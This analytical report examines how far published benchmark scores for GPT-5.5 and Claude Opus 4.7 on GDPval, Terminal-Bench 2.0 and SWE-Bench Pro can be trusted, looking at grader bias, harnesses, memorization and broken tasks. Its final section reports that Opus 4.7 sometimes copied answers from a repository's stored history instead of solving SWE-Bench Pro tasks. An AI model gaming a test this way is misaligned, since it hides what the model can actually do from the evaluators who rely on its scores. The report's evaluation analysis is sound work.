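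The distinction matters because the automated grader seems to favor OpenAI's models. The researchers scored a loss for the model as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, and measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. On average, the automated grader had 66% agreement with human experts, and the experts had 71% agreement with each other. Two graders choosing win or loss at random would reach 50%, so even the professionals often disagreed about which work was better. A consistent preference, unlike random disagreement, does not average out over many comparisons. The automated grader agreed less with the experts when it assessed strong OpenAI models, which the researchers connect to earlier evidence that models favor their own output. If OpenAI did use this grader in April, it would probably have helped GPT-5.5.

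### A test designed by one of the competitors

OpenAI chose the occupations, hired the task writers and graders, and ran the models. The best evidence that it didn't rig the test is that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original results, ahead of GPT-5. Graders judged 47.6% of Claude's deliverables to be at least as good as the professional's. OpenAI had even run Claude through Anthropic's consumer app so that it could use a new feature for creating files. Claude did especially well on layout and visual formats, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Some of Claude's lead therefore came from how its documents looked, which matters in professional work but isn't what most people mean when they ask which model is more capable.

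GDPval may favor OpenAI's models in 2026 even if its 2025 design was fair. OpenAI reports that it trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could improve on GDPval, and that it succeeded. It doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had similar training. Any developer can use the 220 public tasks to improve its models, but OpenAI also has the other 1,100, along with the graders' written reasons for preferring one deliverable to another. Even without cheating, a company that regards GDPval as a good measure of useful work will naturally build models that do well on it, and some of the improvement may be specific to the test.

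### GDPval-AA: other graders, same tasks

Artificial Analysis runs the 220 public tasks in its own harness, Stirrup, which gives every model the same tools. In its version, GDPval-AA, a model does the grading and compares two models' deliverables directly, without a professional's work as the baseline. The judge in the first version was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If model A's rating is *d* points above model B's, A's expected share of wins, with a tie counted as half, is

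E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Opus 4.7 led this ranking at its launch, when Anthropic advertised it as state of the art on GDPval-AA. A week later its rating was 1,753, according to the Aggregate Digest. By then Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) had put GPT-5.5 first with 1,785. Ratings shift as new models and matches are added, and GPT-5.5's lead has shrunk. The April 29 figures below come from an archived Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and the July figures from systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

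| Date in 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Opus 4.7 (max) | Lead | GPT-5.5's expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 23 | 1,785 | 1,753 | 32 | 54.6% |
| April 29 | 1,777 | 1,753 | 24 | 53.4% |
| July 1 | 1,769 | 1,753 | 16 | 52.3% |

The order is the same as in OpenAI's table, but the models are nearly tied. The July ratings have 95% intervals of roughly 25 to 40 points either way, wider than the lead. At high effort, one step below xhigh, GPT-5.5 had the same July rating as Opus 4.7 at its maximum effort.

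GDPval-AA is still useful support for OpenAI's ranking, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supplied the harness or the judge. The judge also doesn't seem to have favored its own model family much. It put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro about 470 points behind GPT-5.5, and Gemini is also far behind in OpenAI's table, at 67.3%. But GDPval-AA uses the tasks OpenAI selected, so it can't show whether a different sample of office work would favor Opus 4.7.

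A model judge may also rate models' work more highly than professionals would. In June, Artificial Analysis introduced a second version with three judges, longer runs and a new scale on which the professionals' own work is rated about 1,000. GPT-5.5 scored 1,531 on that scale, according to systems-analysis.ru. By the Elo formula, it should take about 96% of the points against a professional, but OpenAI's own figure is 84.9% even with every tie counted as a win. The different harness and Elo's extrapolation from matches between models may explain part of this gap, but the gap is still a reason to treat claims of superhuman office work based on automated judging with some suspicion.

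### What a one-off task leaves out of a job

Every GDPval task comes with the context needed to complete it, and the model gets one attempt, so it can't ask the client questions or revise a draft after feedback. OpenAI notes that a lawyer, by contrast, may have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right document to write. The tasks also exclude work that depends on confidential personal data, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge, so the tasks for nurses and police supervisors cover only their paperwork.

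To test how much the supplied context matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out hints such as where to find the data in the reference files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The models in the paper also won less often on tasks that take professionals longer.

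Longer projects seem to be harder still. The Next Web (2026) contrasted GPT-5.4's GDPval result with results on APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor that uses long, multi-step assignments. Success on that test had peaked at around 40%, even with eight tries per task. Newer models have improved on such tests, but a high GDPval score alone doesn't show that a model can run a project.

Someone also has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time for a task when a professional reviews the model's deliverable and redoes the whole job if it isn't good enough:

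T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's running time, R the review time, w the model's success rate and H the time the professional would need alone. In their data, R averaged 109 minutes and H 404. For GPT-5, the saving was small: the work went only 1.12 times as fast, although the model itself was 90 times faster than a person. With the April scores as w and the model's own few minutes ignored, the expected time is about 170 minutes with GPT-5.5 and 189 with Opus 4.7. Both would save more than half of the professional's time, and the 4.6-point gap would be worth about 19 minutes per task. This calculation treats every failure as equally costly, provided the reviewer catches it. One catastrophic mistake that slips through could cancel out the savings from many tasks, and the GDPval score counts it as a single loss.

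## Terminal-Bench 2.0: the same test under different conditions

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is the only coding benchmark in OpenAI's tables on which GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7, scoring 82.7% to 69.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models under different conditions, which could account for some of the 13.3-point gap. Outside testers have since run both models in the same harness, and also each model in its own developer's harness. GPT-5.5 led every time, by between 5 and 14 points.

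### One task, step by step

Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute developed the benchmark. Its 89 tasks fall into 16 categories, including security, data science and games, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026). *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that people wrote and verified the tasks, and that each comes with a sample solution showing one valid approach.

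*Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a page by the independent testing company Vals AI, quotes one of the tasks. The model must use the fastText software library to train a text classifier on a folder of Yelp reviews. It must save the classifier at a specified location in a file smaller than 150 megabytes, and the classifier must correctly label at least 62% of a hidden set of reviews.

A sensible agent would start by listing the files and reading a few reviews to learn the format. Since it can't see the hidden set, it would hold back some of the reviews, train on the rest and measure its accuracy on the ones it held back. Settings that improve accuracy can also make the file bigger, so the agent may have to train several times, and each run uses up part of the time limit. The test script then checks the file. An agent has to pass all of a task's tests to get any credit, so an accurate classifier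 of 151 megabytes gets none.

GPT-5.5 failed all five attempts at this task in a Terminal-Bench leaderboard run that used Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Over the whole benchmark, it passed 366 of 445 attempts. It solved 62 tasks every time, never solved seven, and had mixed results on the other 20.

### The conditions behind 82.7% and 69.4%

| | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in OpenAI's table | 82.7% | 69.4% |
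| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Harness | Not stated, probably Codex CLI or a version of it | Terminus-2 |
| Thinking | xhigh effort | Disabled |
| Attempts per task | Not stated, probably five | Five |
| Memory and processors | Not stated | The task's specified amount guaranteed, up to three times as much allowed |

The benchmark's makers released it with a harness called Terminus-2, which works with any model. Terminus-2 sends the model's keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open.

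OpenAI doesn't name its harness. Buntz describes it as a specialized version of Codex, and the leaderboard run supports this, because GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI scored close to OpenAI's 82.7%. Codesota's *Codex / GPT-5.5*, a page on a site that tracks benchmark results, gives the leaderboard score as 82.0%. OpenAI appears to have averaged several attempts, because no whole number of passes gives 82.7% with fewer than five attempts at each of the 89 tasks. With five attempts, 82.7% would be 368 passes out of 445, only two more than in the leaderboard's task-by-task results.

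Anthropic gave no reason in its launch announcement for switching off Opus 4.7's thinking, but the most likely one is Terminal-Bench 2.0's time limits. In its card for Mythos Preview, published nine days earlier, Anthropic complained that these limits can be quite restrictive, especially for models that think before they act. One result from Vals AI fits this explanation, with the older Opus 4.5 scoring 58.4% without thinking and 53.9% with it. That is a difference of only four tasks, though, and DeepSeek V3.2, in the same ranking, did about one task better with thinking.

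If Anthropic chose the setting for this reason, Opus 4.7 probably scored better with it. The row would then be less unfair to Opus 4.7 than "thinking disabled" suggests.

### One model, four scores

GPT-5.4's scores are the clearest evidence that conditions matter. OpenAI reported 75.1%. Anthropic tested the model in Codex CLI under the benchmark's standard conditions and got 68.3%, about six tasks fewer. Vals AI ran it at xhigh in Terminus-2 and got 58.4%. The highest and lowest scores are almost 17 points apart, more than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in OpenAI's table.

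Anthropic doesn't explain why its result was lower than OpenAI's. It notes that OpenAI used a specialized harness for the 75.1%, and slower model responses or a lower reasoning effort could also have contributed. Anthropic also couldn't reproduce Gemini 3.1 Pro's earlier best results, including those from its own tests in February, and it left Gemini out of the comparison.

The maintainers were preparing corrections to faulty or ambiguous tasks for version 2.1. Anthropic then ran the test with those corrections and a time limit of four hours, roughly four times the usual one. GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, the model's fourth score, and Mythos Preview's rose from 82% to 92.1%.

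Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4 therefore depends heavily on which scores one uses. It is 7 points with OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4, 14 with Anthropic's score under standard conditions, and 17 with the corrected tasks and longer time limits. Anthropic's more generous conditions helped Mythos Preview more than GPT-5.4. That doesn't make them unfair, since a time limit can hide the difference between a model that needs two hours to solve a task and one that would never solve it.

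Anthropic made both changes at once, so its re-run doesn't separate their effects. On the leaderboard, GPT-5.5's score in Codex CLI rose only from 82.0% on version 2.0 to 83.4% on version 2.1. If the corrected tasks raised the other models' scores by about as little, most of the gains in Anthropic's re-run probably came from the extra time.

### How much the computer matters

The machine can also affect the score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different amounts of computing resources and reported the results in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, a post on its engineering blog. The scores with the most and least resources differed by 6 points, and a difference that large had less than a 1% chance of arising by luck alone.

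ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that Anthropic compared six setups and found two separate effects. Each task specifies how much memory and processing power its container gets. If the tester enforces that amount as a strict maximum, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that was going well. Allowing up to three times the specified amount mostly prevents these failures. Beyond that, the extra resources make the test easier by helping agents solve tasks they otherwise couldn't.

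For Opus 4.7, Anthropic set the ceiling at three times the specification, which should have prevented most accidental failures without making the tasks much easier. OpenAI hasn't published its settings. Even if OpenAI had used the most generous setup in the study and Anthropic the least generous, the 6-point difference would explain less than half of the 13.3-point gap. Resources matter more when results are close, and another summary of the study, *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, advises skepticism about differences under 3 points unless the testers document their setups.

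### Two kinds of margin

Each of the 89 tasks is worth 1.1 points, so GPT-5.5's lead of 13.3 points over Opus 4.7 amounts to about 12 tasks. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of command-line work, with one attempt at each, the standard error is 4.0 points for GPT-5.5, 4.9 for Opus 4.7 and 6.3 for the gap. The 95% interval for the gap is 0.9 to 25.7 points. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to between 4.5 and 22.1 points. Luck in the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole lead, but the size of the lead is very uncertain.

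The leaderboard prints much smaller margins, such as 83.4% ± 2.2 for GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI on version 2.1. The task-by-task results for version 2.0 help to explain why. Let xᵢ be the share of the five attempts that GPT-5.5 passed on task i. The standard error from repeating the same 89 tasks is

SE(attempts) = √( Σ xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) / 4 ) / 89 = 1.1 points,

and the standard error when the tasks themselves count as a sample is

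SE(tasks) = √( variance of xᵢ across tasks / 89 ) = 3.4 points.

The corresponding 95% margins are 2.2 and 6.6 points. The smaller one matches the leaderboard's, so the leaderboard's margin most likely covers only random variation between attempts. That margin is right for predicting the result of running the same agent on the same tasks again, but the 6.6-point margin is the right one for predicting how GPT-5.5 would do on other command-line work.

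### Should each model use its developer's harness?

OpenAI has a reasonable case for testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. It says it tuned the Codex experience for the model, and many of its customers will use the two together. A test in an unfamiliar harness could understate the performance those customers would get. The same argument applies to testing Opus 4.7 in Claude Code.

But the result then measures the model and software together, so a developer who builds GPT-5.5 into another product may not get the same performance. It is also harder to treat the models equally because, as Epoch AI points out, some of these tools set or adjust the reasoning effort in ways that a tester can't determine or correct.

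A shared harness gives every model the same tools, but it can still be unfair to models that work slowly. In June, Anthropic replaced Terminus-2 with mini-SWE-agent for its tests of two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It found that Terminus-2 ran out of time 2.7 times as often at xhigh effort because of the way it waits for commands to finish.

The benchmark's maintainers have run both models both ways, which is the best approach. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard has four runs from May 1, 2026 that a member of the Terminal-Bench team carried out and verified. The table shows these runs with later results for Opus 4.8.

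| Harness, on version 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 78.2% | 66.1% | 74.6% |
| Developer's own (Codex CLI or Claude Code) | 83.4% | 69.7% | 78.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 81% or 83% | not reported | 82.7% |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 12.1 points when both use Terminus-2 and by 13.7 points when each uses its developer's harness. Both gaps are close to the 13.3 points in OpenAI's table. Switching from Terminus-2 to the developer's harness raised GPT-5.5's score by 5.2 points and Opus 4.7's by 3.6, so the gap changes little when both models switch. Even GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2 beats Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, by 8.5 points.

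The Terminus-2 scores on the leaderboard are the best available evidence for comparing these models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Neither company ran the tests, and Anthropic reprinted the scores in its May card even though they put GPT-5.5 ahead of both of its own models. However, the leaderboard doesn't list reasoning effort, so the runs used the same harness but may have used different effort settings.

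The mini-SWE-agent results are a reason for some caution, because Opus 4.8 is practically level with GPT-5.5 there but trails it by 3.6 points in Terminus-2. Anthropic does not seem to have put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, since it measured the model at 83% in mini-SWE-agent and Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard, measured it at 81%. Opus 4.8's 8-point gain over its Terminus-2 score may partly come from Anthropic's machines, which were not used for the Terminus-2 run. If Opus 4.7 gained as much, it would score about 74%, still 7 to 9 points behind GPT-5.5.

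OpenAI later published a higher score for GPT-5.5, 88.0% on version 2.1. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports this figure and warns that GPT-5.5's lead over newer Claude models shrinks or reverses when all of them use the same harness. The 88.0% is almost 5 points above the leaderboard's Codex CLI result and almost 10 above its Terminus-2 result, so comparing it with a Claude score from Terminus-2 would be a worse mismatch than the one in the April table.

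### A smaller lead on version 2.0

Vals AI ran both models on the original version 2.0, using Terminus-2 for each. GPT-5.5 scored 73.2% and Opus 4.7 scored 68.5%. The 4.7-point lead is about four tasks and could easily be luck, since its standard error is 6.8 points by the simple formula.

Time limits may explain why GPT-5.5's lead is so much smaller in Vals AI's runs than on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.5 averaged 38 minutes per task in those runs, and Opus 4.7 averaged 11. Anthropic described four hours as roughly four times the usual limit, which implies that a typical task allows about an hour, so GPT-5.5 probably ran out of time on some tasks it could have finished. It also cost more, at $1.82 per task against $0.98, although the two models' prices per token are similar. A customer who needs quick answers might reasonably prefer Opus 4.7 at these scores.

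*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* reports an even lower result. GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 tasks from version 2.0, or 58.3%, in an unmodified Terminus-2. With so few tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 74%, but even the top of that range is well below OpenAI's 82.7%.

Opus 4.7's scores vary much less, from 66.1% to 69.7% across tests by Anthropic and Vals AI and the leaderboard's two runs. The highest score came from Claude Code, where Anthropic had made xhigh the default effort level for Opus 4.7. If the leaderboard's tester kept that default, Opus 4.7 did about as well with plenty of thinking as it had with none in Anthropic's test. The 69.4% in OpenAI's table therefore looks like a fair score for Opus 4.7, and most of the uncertainty is about GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's 82.7% is realistic for someone who uses it in Codex and can wait. In Terminus-2,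 a score in the 70s is more likely.

### The versions that followed

Both versions are now too easy to be very informative about newer models. By October 1, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 87.6% on version 2.1 and GPT-6 Astra 87.3%, both using Terminus-2, a difference of less than one task (Vals AI, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, 2026). Vals AI no longer runs either version on new models.

The maintainers replaced them with Terminal-Bench 3.0, which had 74 harder tasks at its release. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had the best result reported with it, 34.4%, and Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 33.8%. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers addressed the resource problem by following the method in Anthropic's study. They ran the tasks with ample time, memory and processing power, then set limits high enough not to affect the scores. Agents now run out of time less often than in version 3.0, and most of the remaining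 errors are refusals or answers that exceed the length limit.

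## SWE-Bench Pro: memorized answers and faulty tasks

On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.7 solved 64.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 58.6%. This is Opus 4.7's widest lead in OpenAI's tables, and OpenAI marked that row with a warning about memorization. In July 2026, three months after the launch, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use it. These problems make it hard to tell how much of the lead comes from skill at repairing software, though they don't show that GPT-5.5 is the better coder.

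### From a past change to a task

Deng, Da and colleagues introduced the benchmark for Scale AI in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). They took 1,865 tasks from software repositories, which hold a project's code and a record of every change to it. The scores in OpenAI's table are for the 731 public tasks.

To make a task, the builders pick a past change that fixed a bug or added a feature, and restore the project to its state just before that change. The model gets the old code and a written description of what is wrong or missing, and has to produce a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The human programmer's original change is called the gold patch.

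Programmers often submit tests along with a change, and the benchmark reuses those tests for grading. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this method in the older SWE-bench, which SWE-Bench Pro follows. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after the change and catch patches that break something else. The model sees none of these tests, and its patch must pass all of them to get credit.

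This method produces realistic tasks with little work, because the projects' programmers have already written the answers and the tests. But they wrote the tests to check one particular change, not every reasonable solution. The answers are also public, so they can end up in training data.

### Why OpenAI recommended it

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024, had already shown both weaknesses. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove the faulty ones. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limitations.

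OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), or about a sixth of the whole benchmark.

One faulty task comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The description asks for diagrams that take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The original programmer's solution added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The description never mentions the name, so a model can solve the problem and still fail the tests.

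OpenAI also tested for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for each task and let it question another model for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out details. A judge model then rated how much the answers revealed about the task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced parts of the gold patch or the exact description for some tasks. Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

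Contamination and faulty tests can make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the answer can pass a faulty task that an equally skilled model without it would fail. In a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around that version. Knowledge like this probably helped it solve 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

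On February 23, 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro until better tests were ready. It had found contamination in SWE-Bench Pro too, but called the cases "significantly rarer and less egregious". No model could reproduce a complete gold patch word for word. SWE-Bench Pro also left more room for improvement. The best models had once solved only 23.3% of its public tasks.

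Deng and colleagues tried to prevent contamination by using private commercial code and projects with copyleft licenses. These licenses require anyone who distributes software built from the code to release that software on the same terms, which gives companies a reason to leave such code out of training data. But copyleft code is still public, so crawlers can collect it. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the reference solutions for SWE-Bench Pro have not leaked publicly, but it also reports signs of memorization on the benchmark.

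### A lead of about 42 tasks

Opus 4.7 solved roughly 470 of the 731 tasks and GPT-5.5 roughly 428, so the 5.7-point gap amounts to about 42 tasks. By the simple formula, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the two models' results are independent, the gap has a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval of 0.7 to 10.7 points. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, the interval would be 2.2 to 9.2 points.

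Luck in the choice of tasks is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead. By this measure, the result is more reliable than GPT-5.5's lead on GDPval because SWE-Bench Pro has more tasks.

Different harnesses could still explain part of this gap. OpenAI doesn't name the harness used for either score, and a difference of a few points between harnesses would account for much of it.

### The two footnotes

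OpenAI put an asterisk next to SWE-Bench Pro in its launch table. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), an essay accepted by the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, quotes the accompanying note as "labs have noted evidence of memorization."

OpenAI doesn't name the labs or the models in that wording. It had found some cases itself in February, and Anthropic had reported signs of memorization twice in April, so "labs" could well include both companies. The asterisk applies to the whole row, including GPT-5.5's score. But because GPT-5.5 loses in that row, readers could easily take the asterisk as an explanation for the loss, though OpenAI published nothing to support that.

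Anthropic had been more specific a week earlier, in a footnote to its Opus 4.7 launch. It said that its memorization screens had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, and that Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 held when those problems were excluded. On the full set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the improvement is 10.9 points, from 53.4% to 64.3%. Anthropic didn't publish the scores that exclude the flagged problems.

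This is weak evidence about the gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Two Claude models probably share much of their training data. If both had memorized the same 30 answers, that would inflate their scores by a similar amount, and the improvement from one to the other would remain after screening. But screening could still shrink Claude's lead over a GPT model that had not memorized those answers.

Soon after the GPT-5.5 launch, the blogger ddxgz complained in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that Anthropic had advertised 64.3% without giving the score with the flagged problems removed, and that OpenAI had raised the issue without saying whether GPT-5.5 showed the same signs. Both complaints are fair. The blogger also concludes that Opus 4.7's margin is not real, but that goes too far because nobody has published the scores that would show this.

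### How Anthropic screens for memorized answers

Anthropic explains its method in the Mythos Preview card, where it applied the screen to all three SWE-bench tests:

1. A Claude model acting as an auditor compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model had memorized the answer. Signs include copying code word for word where other approaches exist. Anthropic tells the auditor to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce.
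2. A simpler, rule-based check looks for comments that match those in the gold patch. Comments are notes for human readers and don't affect how the code runs, so there is rarely a good reason for two people to write the same ones.
3. If either check flags any attempt by any of the models, Anthropic marks the whole problem as potentially memorized.
4. Anthropic removes the marked problems and recalculates every model's score on the rest.
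5. It repeats the calculation with the auditor's threshold set at many different levels, from very strict to very lenient, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on one arbitrary cutoff.

Anthropic's reference setting is 0.7, which it describes as deliberately broad. This setting removes 8% to 15% of the problems, depending on the benchmark, and narrows Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview leads by 24.4 points on the full SWE-Bench Pro set, so its lead would still be at least 20.9 points. It also stays well ahead at the other settings, although the results become unstable when fewer than about 30 problems are left.

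That is good evidence that memorization doesn't explain most of Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6, though it may still have contributed. When Anthropic loosens the filter to include more of the flagged problems, the older models' scores fall while Mythos Preview's stays about the same. The flagged problems seem to be unusually hard for the older models but not for Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of them. Mythos Preview may also be better at hard problems, and the filter can't show which explanation is right.

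It also isn't always clear what counts as memorization. In one case, the model worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch and reproduced its exact helper functions. The auditor could reasonably flag this attempt, even though the model may not have needed the remembered answer. The opposite error is harder to detect, because a model that remembers how the original programmer solved a problem but writes different code could pass both checks.

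### Could memorization erase the lead over GPT-5.5?

Anthropic screened only Claude models, so its results can't settle the comparison with GPT-5.5. They do make it possible to estimate how uneven memorization would have to be. Suppose a screen removes a share *f* of the tasks, and Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by *d* points on those tasks. Its lead on the remaining tasks is then

(5.7 − f × d) / (1 − f).

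The lead disappears when d = 5.7 / f. If the screen removed 15% of the tasks, Opus 4.7 would have to be ahead by 38 points on them, for example by solving 90% where GPT-5.5 solved 52%. If it removed only 8%, Opus 4.7 would have to be ahead by 71 points. A difference of about 22 points on 15% of the tasks would cut the lead in half.

Differences as large as 38 or 71 points seem unlikely if both companies trained on much of the same public code. Memorization more plausibly accounts for part of the lead. But this calculation covers only memorization that Anthropic's screen can detect, and the screen might flag a different share of tasks if it included GPT-5.5.

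*AgentSeal*, an audit posted on Hugging Face's discussion forum, checked all 731 public tasks against its reference collections of training text and found 12 whose content directly overlapped. Even if Opus 4.7 had solved all 12 from memory and GPT-5.5 had solved none, that would explain only 1.6 points of the gap. But a developer's own training data is private and may include more of the answers, so the true number could be higher than 12.

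### OpenAI's second audit

According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark. OpenAI reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that an automated filter checked the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

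In one review, agents built on Codex investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often clears up a task description that seems vague. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision on whether each task was broken. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

In the other, five experienced software engineers judged each task from its description, tests and gold patch before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

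The faults fall into four main types:

| Fault | What is wrong | Effect on grading |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand a detail that the description doesn't mention, such as a function's name | Working solutions fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The description leaves out a requirement that a model couldn't reasonably infer | Sensible solutions fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature | Incomplete solutions pass |
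| Misleading prompt | The description contradicts the tests or points toward the wrong behavior | Models that follow the description fail |

In OpenAI's clearest example, the task description and the hidden tests disagree about a single space. The task is to convert entries in a table of contents into Markdown, a simple text format. The description specifies the exact spacing, and its examples have one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two. A model that follows the description exactly therefore fails. A model can pass only if it departs from the instructions by luck or already knows the answer.

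The engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories the agents had flagged in 74% of cases. The two groups differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. This fault may be harder for an agent to notice, because nothing visibly goes wrong when a bad solution passes.

OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting a benchmark on which its April model trailed Claude, but the retraction was also embarrassing because OpenAI had publicly recommended that benchmark. The two separate reviews and the concrete example make the finding credible.

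Outside evidence also supports it. In May the startup Datacurve had reported that SWE-Bench Pro's tests produced about 25% false negatives (working solutions that fail) and 8% false positives (faulty solutions that pass). According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations on each task three times, and had a language model judge whether the patches worked. In one case, an agent failed because it had put code directly where it was needed, while the tests required a separate helper function that only the original programmer had written.

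Datacurve's random sample complements OpenAI's audit, which closely examined only the tasks its filter had flagged. The other 445 tasks may contain faults that the filter missed.

### Why 30% broken tasks make the gap hard to read

The best model in OpenAI's July audit passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of those tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so the faults may lower some models' scores more than others and change the ranking.

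Low-coverage tests explain only some of these passes. By the engineers' figures, 65.9% of the tasks are sound and another 9.4% have low-coverage tests as their main fault, for a total of 75.3%. By the agents' figures, the total is 76.7%. A model that solved all of these tasks would still need another 4 to 5 points to reach 80.3%. Those points must come from tasks with some other fault, where a model may have guessed what the tests required, inferred it from the surrounding code or memorized it.

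OpenAI estimates that about 219 of the 731 tasks are broken, which is about five times the 42-task lead of one model over the other. That lead could therefore reflect very different results on the sound tasks. The rows below are invented, but each is consistent with the published scores.

| Opus 4.7's lead on 219 broken tasks | Its lead on 512 sound tasks | Lead on sound tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
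| +60 tasks | −18 tasks | −3.5 |
| +42 tasks | 0 tasks | 0.0 |
| +13 tasks | +29 tasks | +5.7 |
| 0 tasks | +42 tasks | +8.2 |
| −20 tasks | +62 tasks | +12.1 |

If both models fail the broken tasks equally often, Opus 4.7's true lead is 8.2 points, larger than the table suggests. Its lead is smaller, and it could even be behind, if it is better at guessing or remembering what the faulty tests require.

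There is no obvious reason to expect misleading task descriptions to hurt one model more than the other. They should hurt a model that follows instructions closely, but both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 seem to do that. Anthropic warns customers that Opus 4.7 takes instructions more literally than earlier Claude models, and Datacurve found that GPT-5.5 missed fewer stated requirements than any other model it tested.

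OpenAI could resolve much of this by publishing the list of broken tasks and GPT-5.5's result on each task. If Anthropic then published Opus 4.7's results for each task, anyone could compare the models on the sound ones. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its finding but not the labels for individual tasks. He proposes that every leaderboard include an audit trail, with a second score for any cleaner subset of the benchmark.

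### Answers taken from the project's history

Datacurve's audit also found that Opus 4.7 sometimes took the answer from the project's stored history instead of writing its own solution. According to VentureBeat, this happened in more than 12% of the Opus 4.7 runs that Datacurve reviewed and accounted for about 18% of the model's passes. For Opus 4.6, the share of passes was 25%. Gemini models did it in about 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

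Whether this is cheating or resourcefulness is debatable, but it defeats the purpose of the test, because a model that can find the answer may not be able to write one itself.

If 18% of the passes behind Opus 4.7's 64.3% had the same origin, they would account for 11.6 points of its score, about twice its lead over GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 might have solved many of those tasks anyway, and it would keep its lead if it could have solved more than about half of them without help.

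There are good reasons not to apply the 18% directly to the published score. Datacurve reviewed only about 90 runs per model, so the finding rests on roughly 11 runs of Opus 4.7, drawn from 30 tasks. A language model classified the runs, with no human check. Most importantly, the 64.3% comes from Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic hasn't said whether the model had access to the project history.

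If these cases did occur, Anthropic's memorization screen may have caught some of them, because a copied patch looks much like a memorized one. Copying also can't easily explain why Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6, which copied more in Datacurve's sample. But neither point removes the doubt about Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5, which didn't copy at all. Datacurve's finding is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that lead than memorization, which could have inflated both scores.

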